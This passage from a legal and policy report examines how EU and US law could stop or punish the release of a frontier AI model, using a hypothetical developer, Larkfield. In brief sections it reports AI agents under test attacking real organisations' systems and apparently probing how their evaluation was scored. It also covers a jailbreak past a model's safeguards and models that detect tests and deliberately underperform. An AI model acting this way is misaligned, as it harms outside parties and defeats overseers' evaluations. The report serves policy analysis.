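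### The attacks by AI agents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission more specific questions to ask. In the first, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Help Net Security wrote that the model was looking for test answers, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

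On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A setup error had left the test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 14 October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests. Constantin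 relied on the Euronews report and had not verified it independently.

The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

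This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on providers' reports, because if Larkfield does not notice an attack on Lark 4's filters, it cannot report the attack to the AI Office.

Virkkunen said that the Commission usually starts with information requests and could also open investigations. No evaluation, Article 93 request or fine appears to have become public by early December. Uuk reported that the November 2026 open letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

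The AI Office may not have enough people to do this quickly. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It has since added 38 staff to monitor AI companies, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, Christoph notes.

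### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act may not apply to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, included in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act does not cover testing for this reason. If they are right, the Commission cannot fine OpenAI under the Act for what an unreleased model did to Hugging Face.

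Supporters of a wider reading can point to duties that seem to begin before release. The European Commission states that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and Recital 114 calls for evaluations before release. It would be strange if a provider had these duties for a model that the Act did not yet cover. But the lawyers can answer that a provider only has to complete this work by the day of release, and that the Commission can check it only from then on. Article 52's notification deadline is harder to explain this way.

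The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the agents' attacks on real companies may not count as such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended to try its models on outsiders.

The timing of each test may matter more. If a model was already on the EU market when it broke into another company's systems, its provider cannot rely on the exemption for unreleased models. Anthropic's incidents involved three models and dated back to April, so whether the exemption applies may differ by model. Both companies sell other models in the EU, and the Commission can ask whether those have the same security weaknesses. That concern is a sound basis for requesting information, but it does not make an unreleased model subject to Article 55.

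The outcome of the dispute determines how early the Commission could stop Lark 4. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation suggests that it could act before any release, but that regulation cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes. If Larkfield released Lark 4 directly to the public, the Commission could be sure of its powers only from the day of release. If Larkfield first sold access to vetted laboratories in the EU, it would already have placed the model on the market, and the Commission could try to block the public release.

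## Can American authorities stop a deployment?

The federal government has stopped a deployment once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order that led the company to switch off two models for 18 days. California and New York have no comparable power, because their frontier AI laws provide only for fines. To stop Lark 4, either state would have to seek an injunction under older law, and the developer's inability to show that the risk is acceptable would rarely be enough to get one.

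### What the frontier laws allow

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can sue only for civil penalties. The Act provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and these can't keep a model off the market. SB 1047 would have let the state seek injunctions against developers, so the Legislature appears to have left that power out of SB 53 deliberately.

However, SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The amended RAISE Act contains the same clause, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

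The bill amending New York's RAISE Act mentions only civil penalties, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that the state's Attorney General can also seek injunctions. The mistake probably comes from the original Act, since PYMNTS lists injunctions alongside that version's much higher penalties. The new oversight office cannot order a developer to stop a deployment either.

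### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", including one a company is only planning. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. If Larkfield released Lark 4 in breach of a strict limit in its own framework, it would violate SB 53. The state could then ask a court to order Larkfield to follow the framework, and complying would mean taking the model off the market. In this case, the evidence gap would be sufficient grounds for the order.

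Larkfield would object that the legislature made fines the only remedy. The state has the stronger textual argument, because SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty to the Attorney General and preserves existing remedies. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim under the Unfair Competition Law for breaches of a federal banking statute, although Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that statute. Whether the same reasoning extends to SB 53 is unsettled.

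The order would also have to fit the violation. If Larkfield's only offence were calling the risk "negligible", a court would be more likely to order it to correct the claim than to withdraw the model.

The state could argue instead that it is unfair to release a model whose risk nobody knows. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means, but one common test weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. The state has the burden of proof, so it would probably lose as long as evidence about the risk was lacking.

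A preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, requires less proof. If a public authority sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. This presumption would make it easier for the state to show that the possible harm is large enough to justify an injunction, but the state would first have to show that Larkfield probably broke the law.

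### New York's Executive Law

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. She normally has to give the company only five days' notice. A single act can count as repeated if it affects more than one person, and she does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

From January 2027, violations of the RAISE Act could count as illegal acts. The evidence gap would again be enough if Larkfield's own framework forbade the release. The same section probably allows a court to stop a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state if it has not registered, because the RAISE Act forbids such a deployment. Even if Lark 4 were very dangerous, Larkfield could end that case by filing the form and paying its share of the office's costs.

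New York has also extended its consumer law beyond deceptive practices to cover unfair and abusive ones. Hochul signed an amendment on this subject the same day as the RAISE amendment (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8811*, 2026). The state's test for unfairness closely follows the federal one.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community. Prosecutors have brought public nuisance claims against polluters, opioid companies and paint makers, and a court can order a defendant to end the nuisance.

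Courts can act before any harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close and clear a chemical waste site because harm was highly probable. The village had expert evidence on how the chemicals could react and escape. No expert could give comparable evidence about Lark 4, so a court would probably not stop its deployment based only on a fear of catastrophe.

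Another difficulty is that an attacker, not Larkfield, would directly cause the harm. In *People v. Sturm, Ruger* (2003), a New York appeals court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers, partly because criminals had directly caused the harm. Larkfield would make the same argument. The state could reply that Larkfield, unlike a gun maker, keeps control of its product and can restrict it at any time.

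### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices nationwide. It can also ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or about to.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. Larkfield could avoid this charge by honestly describing the gap in its evidence. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. An honest description is no defence to a charge of unfairness, because the people at risk from a pandemic can't protect themselves by declining to use Lark 4.

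The meaning of "likely" would decide the case. In 2016, the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data, holding that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted this reading when it suspended the FTC's order later that year. On the FTC's reading, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe might be enough, though the agency would still have to show that the estimate was sound.

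The court struck down the LabMD order in 2018 because it required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to withhold Lark 4 until its risk was "reasonable" might fail for the same reason. An order to offer the model only to vetted laboratories would be specific enough.

The FTC has also become more reluctant to treat possible misuse of AI as unfair. In December 2025, it set aside its own order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and concluded that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC therefore seems unlikely to sue Larkfield over what its customers might do.

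On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents in an investigation, but opening one does not stop a release.

### OpenAI's promises to two Attorneys General

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives states power over it that they do not have over Larkfield. In October 2025, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a company that pursues a stated public aim as well as profit) controlled by the original nonprofit. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for commitments.

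The most relevant commitment is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which confirms that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

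The committee can act on an evidence gap alone, without proving that a model is dangerous. But it can also approve a model whose risk is unknown, and neither state can make that decision for it.

The states can instead insist that OpenAI respect the committee's role. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety decisions. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, California could ask that court to enforce the memorandum. If the committee had approved the model, the state would have a much weaker case and might have to prove, for example, that the directors had put profit first.

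The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested that a model be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation. On other occasions, the committee's requests for more data caused delays. The group found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. It also did not know whether OpenAI had told them, before the attack on Hugging Face, about earlier failures to contain its models. The committee's power is of little use if its members don't learn about the problems that would justify using that power.

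### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. On 12 June, days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

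The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to the company's statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that CNN had identified Amazon as the partner that found it. Officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

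Anthropic replied that the software flaws found through the jailbreak were "relatively simple" and that other models could find them too. It argued that the government's standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to the whole industry (CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*). CEPA added in an opinion piece that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

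Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and he said no such review was required (S&P Global (2026)).

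As in the dispute over Lark 4, someone had got past the safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about whether the answers were dangerous. The government could act without first settling that question in public, and Anthropic had to win approval before foreign users could return, so the company in effect bore the burden of proof.

The department first let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side explained what had changed technically.

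### Was the order lawful?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters usually concern sales to specific buyers, such as Chinese chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

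Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main weaknesses in the letter. First, the letter covered all foreigners, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries. It also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Second, it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything, because a person who sends a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department's own rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

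The government could reply that rivals can extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He also suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they are necessary to develop other controlled items. The letter, however, targeted the models, not their answers.

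A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Such lawsuits are difficult anyway, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency.

The power also would not stop Larkfield from offering Lark 4 to American citizens and lawful residents if it could verify its users' nationality, so an American planning a biological attack would still have access.

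The Pentagon used a different power against Anthropic earlier in 2026, when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to keep military contractors from using Claude. The designation followed a dispute over military uses of the model, not a finding that its release was too dangerous. It did not stop sales to the public, and a federal judge later paused it.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

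Since June 2026, an executive order has directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau can restrict access to their models if they stay out of this system, S&P Global reported. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said such oversight should not become the long-term default. After what happened to Fable 5, developers may find such requests hard to refuse.

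Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework determines when the government may use its power or what standard it must apply. Larkfield therefore cannot know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government.

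On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so breaking it would not by itself give anyone grounds to stop a deployment. But a company that falsely told its customers it was following the accord could face a claim for deception.

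### Could Washington remove the state laws?

The federal government can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, as the National Law Review notes. In the order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a recommendation for federal legislation.

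An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule that conflicts with it, or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional or already pre-empted. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of December 2026, both state laws still stood.

If Congress pre-empted only the states' frontier AI laws, California and New York could no longer base an injunction on a breach of Larkfield's framework. They could still sue over deception under their general consumer laws. A broader federal statute might remove that option too.

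### How quickly could anyone stop Larkfield?

The times below are rough estimates for a public release of Lark 4 with its current filters. They are counted from when the authority decides to act. The estimates for lawsuits assume that the authority already has the main evidence.

| Route | Is an evidence gap enough? | Time to a first order |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter | In practice, yes, but only for foreign users | Hours |
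| New York Executive Law | Only if Larkfield's framework forbids the release | 1 week to 4 months |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Probably only if the framework forbids the release | 1 week to 4 months |
| FTC injunction | Doubtful | 1 to 6 months |
| Public nuisance | Probably not | Several months or more |

A state lawsuit can take months even when the facts are mostly public. California, for example, sued Uber and Lyft on 5 May 2020 over their drivers' employment status, partly under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge granted a preliminary injunction about 14 weeks later, on 10 August. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later and upheld it in October, but voters changed the law in November before the companies had to comply.

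Suppose Larkfield releases Lark 4 on 1 February 2027 in breach of its own strict framework. The published framework and transparency report might already prove the breach, so New York's Attorney General could sue the next day and ask for a temporary order within about a week. The order would probably cover only Larkfield's business in New York. If Larkfield had adopted a looser framework and described the gap honestly, neither state would have an obvious violation to sue over, and a letter from the Commerce Department would be the only quick way to restrict the model.

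## Is it enough to meet the state of the art?

Meeting the state of the art is not enough for a company that has signed the EU Code of Practice. A signatory must usually assess its model with state-of-the-art methods, but it may release the model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. If the best available methods can't settle that question, using them doesn't justify a release. Article 55 of the AI Act is probably more lenient towards companies that haven't signed the Code. California and New York require developers to describe how they use standards and best practices, but not to reach any particular level.

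### Four yardsticks

A law can judge a developer by what others do or by what others know. Common industry practice is the least demanding standard, because it is whatever most developers do, even if they do it badly. The Code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines two stricter standards. Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and mitigating those risks. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The limit of scientific knowledge is stricter still, because it includes dangers that researchers have established but nobody yet knows how to prevent.

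The table applies the four yardsticks to Lark 4's filters, with invented figures.

| Yardstick | What determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common industry practice | What most developers do | A filter that one attacker in ten gets past |
| Best practice | What providers accept as the best methods | A filter that one attacker in 50 gets past |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology | A university's tested prototype that one attacker in 1,000 gets past |
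| Limit of scientific knowledge | Everything researchers have established | Protection against a newly proven attack that defeats all existing filters |

The Code often requires a measure to be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An appropriate measure may be a best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so the term does not correspond to any single row. A widely used filter could be appropriate if it reliably controlled a risk. If even the university's prototype left the risk too high, Larkfield would need a better filter than anyone has built, or a different safeguard, such as restricting access.

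The Code mainly uses the term "state of the art" for methods of assessing how dangerous a model is. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate the model, bring out its full abilities, work out how harm could happen, estimate the risk and test the safeguards. The safeguards themselves only have to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get past them. In principle, Larkfield could keep an ordinary filter, but it would have to test that filter with the best attacks available.

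According to a recital, appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For example, the developer of a small model that fails even basic biology questions after extra training might not need an expensive laboratory trial. Lark 4 passes Larkfield's biology tests, so no simple method can rule out the risk, and Larkfield's methods have to meet a higher standard. The word "often" leaves some room for argument, but the individual measures on testing contain no such qualification.

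If Larkfield relies on a method to comply with the Code, it must keep track of why it chose that method. It must be able to give its reasons to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't have to keep them in one file. Using the same tests as everyone else would be a poor reason where the Code requires the state of the art.

### The Kalkar decision

German law has ranked similar yardsticks since a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In 1972, the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges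 upheld the Act and distinguished three levels at which a legislature can set such a requirement:

- Generally recognised technical rules reflect the majority opinion among practitioners. Authorities can establish them fairly easily, but they lag behind new technology.
- The state of the art does not require general recognition, which makes it harder for authorities and courts to establish.
- Existing scientific knowledge and technology goes a step further and includes the latest research.

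The legal scholar Peter Marburger (1981) writes in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* that a state-of-the-art solution may be new to industry, but experiments must have shown that it works. He says the highest standard also requires authorities to consider research by outsiders who disagree with the prevailing view, though not every untested theory.

The German "state of the art" standard is close to the Code's. Germany's "generally recognised rules" resemble the Code's "best practice" because both depend on what practitioners accept. The Code doesn't name the highest German standard, although an "appropriate" measure may have to go beyond the state of the art.

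At the highest level, the law can require a precaution that nobody can yet build. Under the full judgment, if science shows that such a precaution is necessary, the authority must refuse the licence. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, misses this point when it describes the highest level as what is "technically feasible". Such a rule would keep Lark 4 off the market until someone found a defence against the new attack in the last row of the table.

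The court accepted that nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty, but it required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and even lower when the possible harm was worse. According to Marburger, the test was whether science and technology made damage appear practically excluded. He pointed out that no calculation can establish whether danger begins at a yearly probability of one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million per plant, so someone has to make a value judgement. For Lark 4, even that judgement would not be enough, because the defensible estimates range from one in a million to one in ten.

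Marburger also argued that costs matter in the grey area between clear danger and acceptable risk. In his view, a company may stop adding precautions when the probability of harm is low enough and the cost of further precautions would be far out of proportion to the safety gained. In case of doubt, safety takes priority. Larkfield could not rely on this argument for a public release, because it can't show that the probability is low enough.

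"State of the art" is less demanding in some other laws. KAN cites the guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, which defines the term as the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost. Manufacturers do not have to use solutions still in development, so the university's prototype would not count. It probably counts under the Code, whose definition mentions neither cost nor availability. Larkfield could still argue that a prototype it can't run for millions of users is not suitable for Lark 4.

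### The standards in SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the text CalMatters reproduces. Industry consensus is a fairly low bar, because it excludes any method the industry has not yet agreed on. Larkfield could comply by listing the standards it uses and saying that it has found none for measuring how much a model would help with a biological weapon.

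From 2027, California's Department of Technology is to advise on redefining the scope of SB 53 in light of new technology, scientific literature and standards, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This advice could change which developers the law covers, but the department can't use it to require better tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that SB 53 "lacks updateability".

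### Who decides what the state of the art is?

Under the Code, the developer is the first to decide whether its methods meet the state of the art, because it chooses them and records its reasons. The AI Office can then disagree. Signatories accept that the chapter must be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance, and the experts who chaired the drafting wanted the Office to keep adding guidance as the technology changes. The Act's scientific panel can help develop evaluation methods, but it can't set binding standards.

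If a dispute reached the EU courts, the judges would make the final decision. They would face the difficulty the German court described, because they could not settle the matter by asking what most practitioners do.

Developers have more control over best practice than over the state of the art. Best practice depends on what providers accept, and only a few companies build models with systemic risk. The state of the art also includes work by universities and government institutes, so a good result from one of them can raise the standard without any company's agreement.

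It is unclear whether the state of the art includes methods that a company keeps secret. Suppose a rival has a filter that stops almost every attacker, but has described it only in its confidential Model Report. Larkfield can't copy the filter because it doesn't know about it, but the AI Office would know that much better protection was possible and might doubt Larkfield's claim to meet the state of the art. The Office could hardly explain its doubts without revealing the rival's secret. The Code recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but it does not require companies to share them with competitors.

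### How far have standards got?

Formal standards could make these decisions more predictable, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no harmonised European standard for Article 55. More general standards exist, such as ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet those requirements without knowing how much its model would help an attacker.

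Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards, but only to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions. For the protection of model weights, where researchers seem to be ahead of the standards bodies, the Code also mentions a report by the research organisation RAND as an example of relevant guidance.

A finished standard would not settle the question permanently. As KAN explains, standards bodies revise a standard once new technology is stable and established on the market, and German courts have recognised that a standard may lag behind accepted practice. By the time a test for frontier models is stable enough to become a standard, the newest models may already pass it easily.

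Until then, the Code is the closest substitute. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices, while CSET calls it "a minimum standard of practice". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the chapter requires at least the state of the art for many tasks. But it dates from July 2025 and rarely prescribes a specific test, so Larkfield can't use it to find the best biology test available in December 2026.

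### When the best methods cannot answer

Some limits of current tests affect even the most careful developer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

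Such a limit can make a safety framework unworkable, because the Code's risk tiers must be measurable. Suppose Larkfield's next tier for loss of control covers models with a time horizon of 40 hours. If METR's tasks show only that Lark 4's horizon is at least 16 hours, it could be 20 hours or 80, so nobody can tell whether the model has reached the tier. Larkfield could lower the tier to 16 hours, but Lark 4 would then have reached it, and the company would need a higher tier that it still couldn't measure.

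Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use. The Code's definition of deception covers detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk, but may not be able to eliminate it.

Suppose testers make 300,000 attempts to get past Lark 4's safeguards and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks, Larkfield can be about 95% confident that no more than one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no successes would be only about 5% (0.99999³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if Lark 4 refuses more often when it recognises a test, the calculation is weak evidence about real attackers, and more attempts of the same kind will not strengthen it.

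Developers can look for signs of this behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of what belongs in the Model Report, because it can affect how well safeguards work. If Larkfield reported this, the AI Office would know that the evidence had become weaker, but Larkfield would still need to replace it with other evidence.

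### Is best effort enough?

A developer that uses the best available methods could argue that the law can't require more. It can't run tests that don't exist, and the Code's recitals describe the search for the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge". The Code also allows qualitative estimates and, in some cases, doesn't require outside evaluators. This argument is fairly strong under Article 55 alone, which doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

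The argument that meeting the state of the art is enough is much weaker under the Code. Measure 4.2 makes release depend on a conclusion that the risk is acceptable, not on the quality of the work behind that conclusion. One purpose of the Code's safety margin is also to allow for what the best tests miss, so the margin would make little sense if using those tests were enough.

The two readings differ on whether Larkfield may go ahead with a public release that uses the best available filters. It may if best effort is enough, but not if the risk must be acceptable, because the highest defensible estimate is still one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Neither reading helps Larkfield if it keeps its weak filters without a good reason.

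Larkfield could try to make best effort sufficient under its own acceptance criteria, by treating a risk as acceptable if state-of-the-art tests have produced no proof of serious danger. Lark 4 would meet that criterion, and Larkfield could claim to have followed Measure 4.2. But Larkfield would also have to justify the criterion under Measure 4.1. A lack of proof can't ensure that a risk is acceptable when the tests could not have settled the question, so the AI Office would have good grounds to reject the criterion.

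Demanding a conclusion that nobody can reach is less unfair than it may seem, because Larkfield doesn't have to answer every scientific question before it can release Lark 4. It can choose a release for which the answer matters less, such as the one to vetted laboratories.

German constitutional law offers some support for this approach. Marburger argues that, because the state has a duty to protect life, it must not permit new technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. This principle binds the German state, not AI developers, but under it insufficient control is a reason to wait even if everyone has made their best effort.

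### Can an industry lower its own standard?

If a law measures companies against their competitors, the standard falls when all of them do badly. Suppose every major developer cuts its biology tests from six weeks to two. Two weeks is then common practice, and may become best practice if providers accept it as good enough. Larkfield could then defend its own two-week tests by pointing out that its competitors do the same. In negligence cases, American courts have long refused to treat an industry's custom as a complete defence, as in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned tugboats without working radios.

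This objection is strong against SB 53's reference to industry consensus, but weaker against the Code's state of the art. The six-week tests remain at the forefront if they still give better results, even if every company abandons them. But developers can slow advances in the state of the art. A company that invents a better test may have to use it on its own models, and outsiders find it hard to develop tests without access to those models. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators access in many cases. It also encourages signatories to advance the state of the art, but does not directly require them to.

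Supporters of a flexible standard reply that a fixed rule would soon be obsolete. The German Federal Constitutional Court gave the same reason in Kalkar, where it called rigid rules a "regression at the expense of safety". In AI, if a law permanently required testing with METR's current tasks, the results would already be unreliable for the strongest models. The AI Act's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations may also become outdated, as the Code's chairs warned.

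The reply is convincing for test methods but not for the level of risk. A biology test stops being useful once every new model passes it, whereas a limit of one catastrophe in 100,000 years means the same whatever the technology. Legislators could therefore set a fixed limit and let the test methods change.

Such a limit would also help counter falling standards if the developer had to prove that its model met the limit. Cutting the biology tests from six weeks to two would then leave Larkfield with less evidence and make it harder to release Lark 4, even if every competitor had made the same cut.

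## Could deploying without ruling out catastrophe be negligent?

Yes, but if Larkfield releases Lark 4 and it does no harm, a private plaintiff has no negligence claim, however risky the release was. After an attack, a victim has to prove that Larkfield took too little care and that this caused her injury. The evidence gap can help her prove carelessness, because Larkfield knew that it did not know the risk. But it can also make it harder to prove that she would not have been injured without Lark 4.

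Take the earlier example of 1 May 2027, when an attacker used the public version of Lark 4, with its current filters, to injure 60 people. Suppose one of them sues in California. She has to prove five elements, each by a preponderance of the evidence:

- duty: Larkfield owed her reasonable care;
- breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken;
- factual cause: she would have escaped injury if Larkfield had taken that care;
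- proximate cause: the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness for the law to hold Larkfield responsible;
- harm: she suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates.

American negligence law comes mainly from court decisions and differs from state to state.

### Duty

A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an essay in Lawfare explains. A victim can therefore bring a negligence claim against Larkfield without having a contract with it or having used Lark 4. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence also covers harm from stolen weights or from a model the developer uses only internally.

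Courts can still decide that a company owes no duty for a whole category of harm. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to prevent COVID-19 from spreading to their workers' households. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but feared an unmanageable number of claims. Larkfield could cite this decision if an engineered virus infected millions, but the decision would be less persuasive against someone injured in the attack itself.

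### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge whose attendant had been ashore for 21 hours broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board (*B*) with the probability that the barge would break loose (*P*) multiplied by the resulting loss (*L*). Under this test, a company that omits a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible.

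Juries rarely see this formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the *Restatement*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, names the same three factors.

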